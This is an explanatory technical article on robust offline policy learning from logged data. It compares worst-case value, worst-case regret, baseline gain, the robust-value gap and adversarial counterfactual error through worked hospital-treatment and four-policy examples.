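# Worst-case regret and adversarial counterfactual error in robust offline policy learning

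## Learning a policy from logged data for a world that may differ

Offline policy learning is the task of finding a good rule for making decisions, called a *policy*, from records of decisions that other people or systems have made, called *logged data*. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to earn reward. Most reinforcement learning lets the learner try an action and see what happens, but offline learning uses only existing records, usually because trials would be slow, expensive or dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that has to improve its treatment policy from the medical records it already holds.

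Robust offline policy learning also considers that the policy may be deployed in a world that differs from the one that produced the log, or that someone may tamper with the data or with what the policy observes. Researchers disagree about which quantity a policy should optimize in that situation. The options include its lowest value, its largest shortfall from the best policy, and its smallest gain over a baseline. All of these quantities are built from the same few ideas.

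### One decision at a time

In the simplest setting each record has three parts: a context $x$, which is what the decision-maker knew; an action $a$; and a reward $r$. Behind each record stand several *potential outcomes*. $Y(a)$ is the reward that would follow if the decision-maker took action $a$, and the log shows it only for the action actually taken. The *behaviour policy* $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the probability with which whoever collected the data chose action $a$ in context $x$. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in a world $P$ is its expected reward there:

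$$V_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big].$$

This number is hard to estimate for a policy that did not collect the data. Suppose a hospital has given either drug A or drug B to each of 200 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

| Patients | Drug | Probability under the behaviour policy | Records | Recoveries | Weight for "always B" |
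|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 0 |
| Mild | B | 0.2 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Severe | A | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Severe | B | 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 1.25 |

A simple count favours drug A, with 70 recoveries in 100 against 58 in 100 for drug B. The count is unfair, because the doctors gave B mostly to the severe cases. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. It multiplies each reward by the ratio between the probability of the action under the new policy and its probability under the behaviour policy, and then averages over the $n$ records:

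$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

For "always B" this gives $(5\cdot 18+1.25\cdot 40)/200=0.70$. For "always A" it gives $(1.25\cdot 64+5\cdot 6)/200=0.55$, so the ranking reverses. The doctors gave B to only one mild patient in five, so each mild patient who got it counts five times. In expectation, the $\pi_0$ in the denominator cancels the probability $\pi_0$ with which the doctors chose the action, leaving the average reward under $\pi$. The estimate is unbiased as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

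A stronger form of that condition, *overlap*, requires every action to have at least a fixed minimum probability in every context. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) state it alongside a second standard assumption, *unconfoundedness*, which means that among patients with the same recorded context, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes.

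Large weights make the estimate noisy. One more recovery among the mild patients on B would move the estimate for "always B" by 0.025, four times as much as one more recovery among the severe patients. The amount of noise depends heavily on how the logging policy chose actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which the policy under evaluation spreads its choices over the ten best actions. When the logging policy tried all actions equally often and the sample was small, many of the estimates were near zero or one.

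### Many decisions in a row

Often today's action changes tomorrow's situation, as when a drug alters the patient's condition before the next visit. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the policy sees a *state* $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A *transition model* $P(s'\mid s,a)$ then gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given starting state:

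$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The value $V_P(\pi)$ of the policy is the average of this function over starting states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this bound the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards still matter.

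Importance weighting extends to this setting but works poorly over long sequences of decisions, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the new policy always takes the first. Over 20 steps, only about one logged sequence in a million agrees with the new policy, and that sequence gets a weight of about a million. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon.

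The *Bellman equation* offers a way round it. The value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the policy lands next:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

A machine earns 1 a day while it works and has a 10% chance each day of breaking down for good. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, its value satisfies $V=1+0.9\cdot 0.9\cdot V$, so $V\approx 5.26$, which we can calculate without simulating the machine's life. In general, this method needs only estimates of what each action does in each state, and any logged sequence that passed through a state can contribute to the estimates for that state.

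Replacing the average over actions in the same equation with the maximum lets us find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one. The bracketed quantity, the value of taking a particular action first, is often called the *Q-function* (the letter is unrelated to a world $Q$). When the transition model is known, an algorithm can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly. Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

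### Coverage, and policies that look good by luck

All of this depends on *coverage*, which is how well the log represents the states and actions a policy would reach. A common measure is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the log. In the hospital example, half of the decisions under "always B" would give B to a mild patient, but only a tenth of the logged decisions do, so the ratio is 5. A ratio near 1 for the best policy means the log consists of nearly expert decisions.

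When the ratio for the best policy is finite, the number of records needed to come close to that policy grows in proportion to the ratio. When the ratio is infinite, the best policy relies on something absent from the log. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can then be guaranteed to do better than the behaviour policy.

Covering one good policy (*single-policy coverage*) is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy (*all-policy coverage*). If there are two actions at each of 20 steps and every sequence of actions leads somewhere new, there are about a million paths, too many for a log of reasonable size to cover.

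Poor coverage of bad actions can do harm even when the log covers the good action well. Chen and colleagues give an example in which action 1 has a true mean reward of 1 and appears in the log $N-1$ times, while action 2 has a true mean of 0 and appears once. Rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner who picks the action with the higher average will pick action 2 whenever its single reward exceeds the average for action 1. The average for action 1 is below 1 half the time, and the single reward exceeds 1 at least 15% of the time, so the learner loses at least 0.075 on average. This holds however large $N$ is, because the error comes from action 2. With very large $N$, the chance of the wrong choice settles at about 16%. With ten actions like action 2, each tried once, it would rise to about 82%, since the learner chooses wrongly if any one of their rewards exceeds the average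 for action 1.

The Bellman equation can make this worse. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains that the update takes a maximum over next actions, including actions absent from the data, so it tends to select the most overestimated values. These errors then feed into the values of earlier states, and the learned policy seeks rewards that do not exist. A common remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the log.

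### Four ways in which deployment can differ from the log

So far we have assumed that the world at deployment is the one that produced the log, and that the log describes it correctly. This assumption fails most plainly when the world has changed. The population may shift. In a hospital where 80% of patients are severe cases, for example, the value of "always B" is 0.58 instead of 0.70. The rewards may also shift while the population stays the same. Wang and colleagues mention customers whose behaviour changes over time, and similar groups of buyers who prefer different product features in developed and emerging markets.

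Changes in contexts and changes in rewards need to be handled differently. An analyst can usually observe the contexts in the new population and reweight the log to match them, but can't observe the new rewards until the policy has acted. Suppose an infection becomes resistant and the recovery rate of severe patients on B drops from 0.5 to 0.1. "Always B" then has a value of 0.50, less than the 0.55 of "always A", but the old records contain no sign of the change. In problems with many steps, the transition model can also change, for instance between a simulator and the real environment.

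A log can also mislead when the world has not changed, because some unrecorded factor influenced past actions. If the hospital's files omitted severity, an analyst would see that doctors used each drug half the time, give every record for the chosen drug a weight of 2, and arrive at 0.70 for "always A" and 0.58 for "always B". This repeats the unfair count, and the analyst cannot correct it without the severity data. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong numbers. A factor that affects both the action and the outcome is a *confounder*. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of exercise and heart disease, where genes may influence both a person's likelihood of exercising and their risk of illness.

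An intruder may also alter the data deliberately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), mentions a model from robust statistics in which arbitrary points replace some fraction of the observed ones. With importance weighting, an intruder can change the estimate most by altering the records with the largest weights. Relabelling seven of the 18 recoveries among mild patients on B as failures changes only 3.5% of the log, but it cuts the estimate for "always B" from 0.70 to 0.525, below that for "always A".

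Finally, the log may be uncorrupted and the world unchanged, but an attacker may alter the policy's input at deployment. Such an *observation attack* makes a bounded change to the input without changing the true state. It resembles adversarial examples in image recognition, where small perturbations cause a model to make a wrong prediction. In the example of the hospital with the resistant infection, a policy that has learned to give B to mild patients and A to severe ones has a value of 0.60. If an attacker swaps the severity entry on every chart, the value falls to 0.45, though no patient's condition has changed. Over many steps the loss can build up, because wrong actions lead to worse true states later.

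### Ambiguity sets

To prepare a policy for a changed world, an analyst has to specify an *ambiguity set*, the collection of possible worlds the policy should be protected against. This set usually contains every distribution within a certain distance, the *radius*, of a reference distribution estimated from the log. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the problem is ordinary offline learning.

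Three ways of measuring the distance are common. A *likelihood-ratio* set contains every distribution that gives each outcome a probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference. A *Kullback-Leibler* set contains every distribution $Q$ whose divergence from the reference $P$, defined as $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(dQ/dP)]$, is at most the radius. A *Wasserstein* set contains every distribution that can be made from the reference by moving probability between outcomes, where the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it moves, add up to at most the radius.

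The Kullback-Leibler version is the most common of the divergence-based sets, according to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes. Its radius has no natural unit. In the log, for example, severe patients on drug B recover half the time. A radius of 0.01 allows that rate to fall to about 0.43, and a radius of 0.1 to about 0.28. In problems with many steps, analysts often draw a separate set of this kind around the transition probabilities for each state and action.

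The choice of distance also determines whether the policy prepares for events absent from the log. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set around the observed data gives such events zero probability. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that a Wasserstein set of any positive radius includes distributions in which they occur.

The right size for the radius depends on its purpose. If the only concern is that the sample is small, the radius can shrink as records accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues describe how the robust problem then becomes the ordinary one. But if the new hospital differs from the old one, the analyst can't learn by how much from more of the old hospital's records. The radius then has to be based on other evidence, such as measured differences between hospitals or between one year and the next.

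## What regret and counterfactual error measure

A policy has a value in each world of the ambiguity set. To rank policies, an analyst has to turn those values into a single score. Researchers use several scores, which differ mainly in what they compare the policy with.

In an invented example, an analyst must pick one of four policies without knowing which of two worlds, one normal and one hostile, will hold. Policy A is worth 4 in the normal world and 3 in the hostile one. B is worth 9 and 2, C is worth 5 and 2.5, and D is worth 1 in both. C is the baseline, the policy already in use.

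In the formulas below, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. $V(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ without an observation attack, and $U(\pi)$ is its value under such an attack.

| Score | Formula | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | $\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} V_Q(\pi)$ | None |
| Worst-case regret | $\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\big[\max_{\pi'}V_Q(\pi')-V_Q(\pi)\big]$ | The best policy in the same world |
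| Worst-case gain | $\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\big[V_Q(\pi)-V_Q(\pi_b)\big]$ | A fixed baseline |
| Robust-value gap | $\max_{\pi'}\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}V_Q(\pi')-\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}V_Q(\pi)$ | The best attainable worst-case value |
| Adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) | $V(\pi)-U(\pi)$ | The same policy without an attack |

For the last score, the hostile column is the policy's value when an attacker alters the policy's observations. Higher is better for worst-case value and worst-case gain, and lower is better for the other three scores.

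| Policy | Normal | Hostile | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Worst-case gain over C | Robust-value gap | ACoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

### Worst-case value, regret and gain

An analyst who maximizes the worst-case value chooses A, which is worth at least 3 whatever happens. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) traces this maximin rule to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. The rule is attractive because it guarantees a minimum value. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) describes a state government that must use a trial from another state to decide whom to admit to an employment programme. If the government picks the admission rule with the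 highest worst-case value, average earnings will be at least that high, provided its own population belongs to the ambiguity set.

A policy's worst-case value doesn't depend on what other policies could have achieved. A's worst-case value is 3 whether the best policy in the normal world is worth 9 or 900. Worst-case regret does depend on the alternatives, because it compares the policy with the best one for each world. In the normal world, B is best and A falls 5 short. In the hostile world, A is best and B falls only 1 short. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore selects B. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 because Wald's seemed too conservative.

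A policy can have a high worst-case value and still have large regret, as Policy A does. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove more generally that distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which optimizes the worst case, does not guarantee uniformly small regret across the ambiguity set. They call their alternative minimax regret optimization. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, call the same idea distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) and use a Wasserstein ambiguity set.

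Worst-case gain compares each policy with one fixed baseline, such as the behaviour policy, instead of with the best policy for each world. The baseline always scores zero against itself, so an analyst who maximises worst-case gain switches only to a policy that does at least as well in every world. With C as the baseline, the analyst keeps C, because A is worth 1 less in the normal world and B is worth 0.5 less in the hostile one. If the analyst could choose at random between A and B, using B a quarter of the time would be worth 5.25 on average in the normal world and 2.75 in the hostile one, which is 0.25 more than C in each.

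Each of the three scores is the worst result across worlds after subtracting a benchmark from the policy's value. The benchmark is zero for worst-case value, the best policy's value for regret (which also reverses the sign), and the baseline's value for gain. These benchmarks can vary from world to world, but they don't depend on the policy being evaluated. ACoE instead uses the policy's own value without an attack as the benchmark, so a policy can improve its score by doing worse when nobody attacks.

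### The loss from an attack

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) defines ACoE as $V-U$, with the same policy in both terms. In the full definition, $V$ starts from the state the policy observes, as if the observation were correct. $U$ starts from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the true states that could have produced the observation.

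An analyst who minimizes only ACoE chooses D. D loses no value to the attack, but its value is lower than every other policy's in both worlds.

Policies like D are easy to construct, because an attack on observations can't change the actions of a policy that ignores them. In the hospital with the resistant infection, "always A" has a value of 0.55 and "always B" has a value of 0.50 whatever the charts contain, so both have an ACoE of zero even though "always A" is better. The policy that chooses by severity has an ACoE of 0.15, the amount it loses when the attacker swaps the entries.

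For this reason Belaire and colleagues combine the loss with the value. They aim for a policy with a high value and a low ACoE, with a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the loss counts. With the exact ACoE, this objective has a simple rearrangement:

$$V-\lambda(V-U)=(1-\lambda)V+\lambda U.$$

For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the policy's expected value if an attack happens with probability $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, only the value under attack remains. If the attacker always finds the most damaging attack on the chosen policy, maximizing this value is the maximin rule applied to attacks. Above 1, the weight on $V$ is negative, so if two policies have the same value under attack, the one that does better without an attack scores worse.

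In the example, the scores are $4-\lambda$ for A, $9-7\lambda$ for B, $5-2.5\lambda$ for C and 1 for D. B ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 5/6, A when it is between 5/6 and 3, and D when it is above 3. C never ranks first, because A or B scores higher than C for every $\lambda$.

So for any $\lambda$ up to 1, penalizing ACoE is a compromise between value without an attack and value under one. Belaire and colleagues set $\lambda=0.2$ in their main experiments and also tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. With the exact ACoE, all of these settings would give at least half the weight to value without an attack. But the algorithm subtracts C-ACoE, a surrogate that adds up one-step reward differences, so how well the identity describes the training objective depends on how closely C-ACoE matches ACoE.

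An earlier paper from an overlapping group used a different name for the same kind of difference. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call $V-U$ "regret", and they call the policy that minimizes its maximum over attackers the "minimax regret policy". No other policy appears in their formula. Write $V^{\pi,\mu}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ when the attacker uses the rule $\mu$ to alter observations. Savage's regret would then be

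$$\max_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi',\mu}-V^{\pi,\mu}\Big].$$

Savage's definition of regret compares the policy with the best response to the same attack. The attacker can also leave the observations unchanged, so regret without an attack counts too. In the four-policy example, D is the minimax regret policy when regret is defined as $V-U$. Under Savage's definition, the minimax regret policy is B, and D has the largest regret of the four, at 8.

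The earlier paper partly addresses this problem. It warns that its method for minimizing regret alone can degrade performance when there is no attack, and it proposes maximizing $V-\beta\cdot\text{CCER}$ instead, where CCER is its surrogate for the loss and $\beta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The later paper replaces the word "regret" with "counterfactual error" and contrasts its objective with policy regret. "Counterfactual error" is the better name because the quantity measures how much reward a policy loses to the attack and does not estimate how much more a better policy would have received.

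### "Robust regret" as a gap between worst cases

Many papers on learning from logged data use "regret" for the robust-value gap. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) defines a policy's regret as the gap between its worst-case value and the highest worst-case value of any policy. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) applies the same formula to a seller's revenue and calls the result "distributionally robust regret". Kurtz and van Parys call the gap "adversarial regret". Their adversary chooses the world, whereas the attacker in ACoE tampers with observations.

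The best attainable worst-case value is the same for every policy, so subtracting each policy's worst-case value from it doesn't change the ranking. The policy with the smallest gap is therefore the maximin policy. Policy A has a gap of zero, even though B is worth 5 more in the normal world.

The gap is never larger than the worst-case regret, as Kurtz and van Parys point out. To see why, let $Q$ be the world in which policy $\pi$ does worst. No policy's worst-case value can exceed its value in $Q$, so

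$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{Q'\in\mathcal{Q}}V_{Q'}(\pi')-V_Q(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}V_Q(\pi')-V_Q(\pi).$$

The left side is the robust-value gap. The right side is the regret of $\pi$ in one particular world, which is at most the worst-case regret of $\pi$. An upper bound on worst-case regret is therefore also an upper bound on the gap, but a small gap does not guarantee small regret. For example, A has a gap of 0 and a regret of 5.

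The gap becomes a separate criterion when the analyst doesn't know how large the ambiguity set should be. The method of Kurtz and van Parys controls the gap at every radius of the set at once. Suppose a small radius admits only the normal world and a larger one admits both. The gaps at the small and large radius are then 5 and 0 for A, 0 and 1 for B, 4 and 0.5 for C, and 8 and 2 for D. An analyst who minimizes the larger of the two gaps chooses B.

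These maxima equal the worst-case regrets only because the hostile world is no better than the normal one for any of the four policies. If the set also contains worlds more favourable than the normal one, regret includes the opportunities missed in those worlds, while the gap does not. Kurtz and van Parys give an example in which a planner has to place a hub for customers whose locations are uncertain. Their method and minimax regret lead to different locations for the hub.

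### Regret that disappears with more data

Papers that measure the robust-value gap usually ask how fast it shrinks as the log grows. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, study one decision at a time, with separate ambiguity sets for the contexts and the rewards. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap of their learned policy is at most

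$$c\,D\,C^{\star}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $D$ is the largest possible reward, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of contexts and actions. $C^{\star}$ measures how poorly the log covers the actions of the best robust policy, allowing for the worst shift in contexts. The constant $c$ is about 7.5.

Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound. In simulations with more than four million records, the gap fell in proportion to $n^{-0.5004}$, almost exactly the formula's rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Luong and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest cases, no learner can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

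This regret comes from having a finite sample. As records accumulate, the ambiguity set stays the same size, and the learner gradually identifies the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is A in the four-policy example. With unlimited data the learner would choose A and have zero regret, but it would still earn 5 less than B in the normal world.

Worst-case regret comes from not knowing which world the policy will face, and more records from the old world don't remove that uncertainty. Even when the analyst knows all eight values in the example exactly, the smallest worst-case regret among the four policies is 1, because no policy is best in both worlds. Worst-case regret can reach zero only if one policy is best in every world of the ambiguity set, so a theorem that "regret" goes to zero while the set stays the same size is probably about the robust-value gap.

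### Knowing the distribution or knowing the outcome

The comparator in worst-case regret can also have two different amounts of knowledge. *Ex-ante regret* compares a policy with one whose designer knows the true distribution but not what will happen on a particular day. *Ex-post regret* compares it with someone who sees the outcome in advance and picks the best action each time. Write $r(\pi,\xi)$ for the reward of policy $\pi$ when the outcome is $\xi$. The two versions are

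$$R_{\text{ante}}(\pi)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big\{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_Q[r(\pi',\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r(\pi,\xi)]\Big\},$$

$$R_{\text{post}}(\pi)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\max_{\pi'}r(\pi',\xi)-r(\pi,\xi)\Big].$$

Ex-post regret differs from ex-ante regret only in that the inner maximum moves inside the expectation. It is always at least as large, since someone who sees the outcome can still do whatever the best policy for the distribution would do. Fiechtner and Blanchet write both formulas in terms of losses, which swaps maxima and minima but leaves the regret unchanged. Worst-case regret in the table of definitions is the ex-ante version.

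Fiechtner and Blanchet use the example of a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 each and sells them at 2. If daily demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the vendor knows this, the best order is about 116 papers, and placing it gives an ex-ante regret of zero. Someone who knew each day's demand in advance would never have papers left over or run out, and would earn about 2.1 more per day on average. This difference is the vendor's ex-post regret, and knowing the distribution cannot remove it.

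When there is only one possible distribution, the two versions still lead to the same decision, because the rewards of the person with foresight don't depend on what the vendor orders. With several distributions, the advantage of foresight can differ between them, which can change the decision.

For example, suppose that in the normal world each of the four policies earns a fixed amount every day. In the hostile world there are four equally likely kinds of day, and each policy earns something on only one of them: 12 for A, 8 for B, 10 for C and 4 for D. Their average values are still 3, 2, 2.5 and 1, so the ex-ante regrets don't change and B is still the choice.

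Someone who could see what kind of day was coming would earn 8.5 on average in the hostile world. A earns 5.5 less than that, B 6.5 less, C 6 less and D 7.5 less. In the normal world, the shortfalls are still 5, 0, 4 and 8. The worst-case ex-post regrets are therefore 5.5, 6.5, 6 and 8, and A has the smallest.

The names do little to distinguish the versions of regret. Bitar's *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) minimizes ex-post regret, while a paper by Fiechtner and Blanchet with almost the same title minimizes ex-ante regret. Bitar's problems have linear costs with unknown coefficients. Once the coefficients are known, one can calculate the cost of every possible decision, so past data show how much knowing the coefficients in advance would have lowered the cost.

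Logged decisions don't allow this, because each record contains the reward of only one action. Suppose that drug A and drug B each cure half of all patients. If the same patients respond to both drugs, a doctor with perfect foresight also cures half. If each patient responds to exactly one drug, the doctor cures everyone. The two cases produce identical records, even in a randomized trial. As Kido notes, experimental data never identify the joint distribution of potential outcomes. Ex-ante regret avoids this problem because it depends only on the average reward of each action in each context.

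## The case for guarding the worst-case value

A hospital that adopts a learned treatment policy has to tell its patients and its regulator what to expect. If it has maximized the worst-case value, it can promise a minimum average recovery rate, provided the new population belongs to the ambiguity set. The hospital can check this promise against outcomes. If the recovery rate among many patients stays well below the minimum, either the population was outside the set or there was too little logged data to estimate the minimum accurately. A promise about regret is harder to check because nobody observes how the best policy for the new population would have performed.

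Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, describe the floor as a kind of insurance. Their typical user is a firm entering a new market, where a poor first policy can drive away buyers whose data the firm needs to improve it. The premium is the value the firm gives up for protection. The firm can set a limit on the premium and then choose the largest radius within that limit. They set worst-case regret aside because it does not shrink to zero as the amount of logged data grows.

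Guarding the worst-case value can also be justified from axioms. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2021) cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Minimizing worst-case regret cannot satisfy the same axioms, because adding a third policy can reverse its ranking of the other two. This argument only persuades people who accept the axioms.

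### Reducing the worst case to one variable

Blanchet and colleagues place a Kullback-Leibler set of radius $\delta$ around $P$, the joint distribution of contexts and potential outcomes behind the log. Finding a policy's worst-case value then seems to require a search over infinitely many distributions. To avoid this, they attach a price $\alpha$ to each unit of divergence from $P$. For a given price, the most damaging distribution has a simple form: it multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to $e^{-Y/\alpha}$, so low rewards become more likely. Substituting this distribution back in leaves a problem with one unknown, called the *dual*:

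$$\min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[Y(\pi(X))]=\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

The only expectation on the right is under $P$, so the analyst can estimate it from the log by importance weighting:

$$\hat W(\pi,\alpha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If $\pi$ would have taken the logged action, the weight $w_i$ is one over the behaviour policy's probability of that action. Otherwise it is zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ makes the estimate more stable. The weights must also stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues point out that another estimator that puts them inside does not converge to the right answer as the log grows.

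In the hospital's log, the weighted records for "always B" contain 70% recoveries and 30% failures, so $\hat W=0.3+0.7e^{-1/\alpha}$. With a radius of 0.1, the expression to maximize takes these values:

| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual objective | 0.415 | 0.484 | 0.485 | 0.444 | 0.178 |

The maximum is about 0.485. In the corresponding worst world, failures are 1.72 times as likely as in the log and recoveries are 0.69 times as likely. The hospital can therefore promise a recovery rate of about 48%, compared with the 70% it would expect if nothing changed.

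The same calculation for "always A" gives 0.33, so B still ranks higher. When every reward is 0 or 1, a joint set of this kind can never change the ranking, because a higher recovery rate always gives a higher floor. It can change the ranking when some policies have more widely spread rewards than others. Suppose a third drug gives every patient a partial recovery, worth 0.5 for 60% of patients and 0.8 for the rest. Its average is only 0.62, but its floor at a radius of 0.1 is 0.56. The maximin rule ranks it above B at any radius above about 0.03. The premium, in Blanchet and colleagues' sense, is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14. If the world has not changed, the hospital loses only 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08.

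In their simulations, too, the robust policy favoured actions with less variable rewards, a sensitivity to noise that critics count against the rule.

To learn a policy, the algorithm alternates between finding the policy with the smallest $\hat W$ for the current $\alpha$ and updating $\alpha$ for that policy. If it solves each step exactly, the estimated floor never falls, though the search can stop at a local maximum. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, if the behaviour policy is known and gives every action some minimum probability, the policy with the highest estimated floor has a robust-value gap that shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their upper bound does not depend on $\delta$, so by this measure guarding against a larger shift does not require more data.

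### Separate limits for contexts and rewards

A single uncertainty set for the whole distribution lets the adversary use its entire budget wherever it does the most harm. The adversary may use part of that budget on scenarios the hospital can rule out, such as a patient mix that differs from the new one the hospital already knows.

Wang and colleagues therefore keep the contexts fixed and let only the rewards shift, by at most $\delta$ within each context. This set is contained in the joint set with the same radius, so its worst-case value is at least as high. For "always B" at a radius of 0.1, the worst recovery rate is 0.74 for mild patients and 0.28 for severe ones. The average is 0.51, compared with 0.485 for the joint set.

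The dual now has a separate $\alpha$ for every context, and these values also depend on the policy. Refitting them for each candidate is infeasible when there are infinitely many policies. But a policy's reward in any one context is the reward of the action it takes there, so Wang and colleagues fit the values once per action and reuse them. Their gap also shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, again with a matching lower bound, and they estimate the behaviour policy instead of assuming it is known.

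In a simulation with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, Wang and colleagues' policy had a worst-case value of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for a version of Blanchet and colleagues' method. This test favours Wang and colleagues' method, which optimizes the worst-case value over the same set that the test uses. When they instead perturbed the rewards at random and recorded the worst result, the scores were much closer, at 0.217 and 0.202.

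If contexts and rewards may both shift, the analyst can give each its own radius. Mu and colleagues did this in 2022 with two Kullback-Leibler sets, but their guarantee required the log to cover every action in every context. Luong and colleagues propose a learner that drops this requirement and uses sets based on *optimal transport*, which generalize Wasserstein sets by letting the analyst decide how much each change counts toward the radius. For instance, moving probability between two clinically similar patient states can count much less than moving it between very different ones.

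The learner computes the worst-case average reward for each context-action pair. It then subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the pair's records accumulate, and sets any negative result to zero. Finally, it scores each policy under the worst permitted mix of contexts and picks the highest-scoring one.

How much data this takes depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C^\star=\max_{P}\sum_x\frac{P(x)}{\sqrt{P_0(x)}}\sum_a\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid x)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(a\mid x)}},$$

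where $P_0$ is the mix of contexts in the log, $P$ ranges over the permitted mixes, and $\pi^\star$ is the best robust policy. In the hospital, suppose $\pi^\star$ is "always B". With no shift in the patient mix, $C^\star$ is 2.37. If the share of mild patients could rise from 50% to 80%, it would be 2.85, because the log contains few mild patients on B. The bound on the gap is proportional to $C^\star/\sqrt n$, so achieving the same bound would take 44% more records.

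Actions that $\pi^\star$ never takes don't appear in the formula, though every context must appear in the log. In one simulation, Luong and colleagues held $C^\star$ fixed and made a bad action much rarer in the log, and the gap fell by 4% to 8%. Their lower bound also contains $C^\star$, so in general a learner cannot avoid depending on it.

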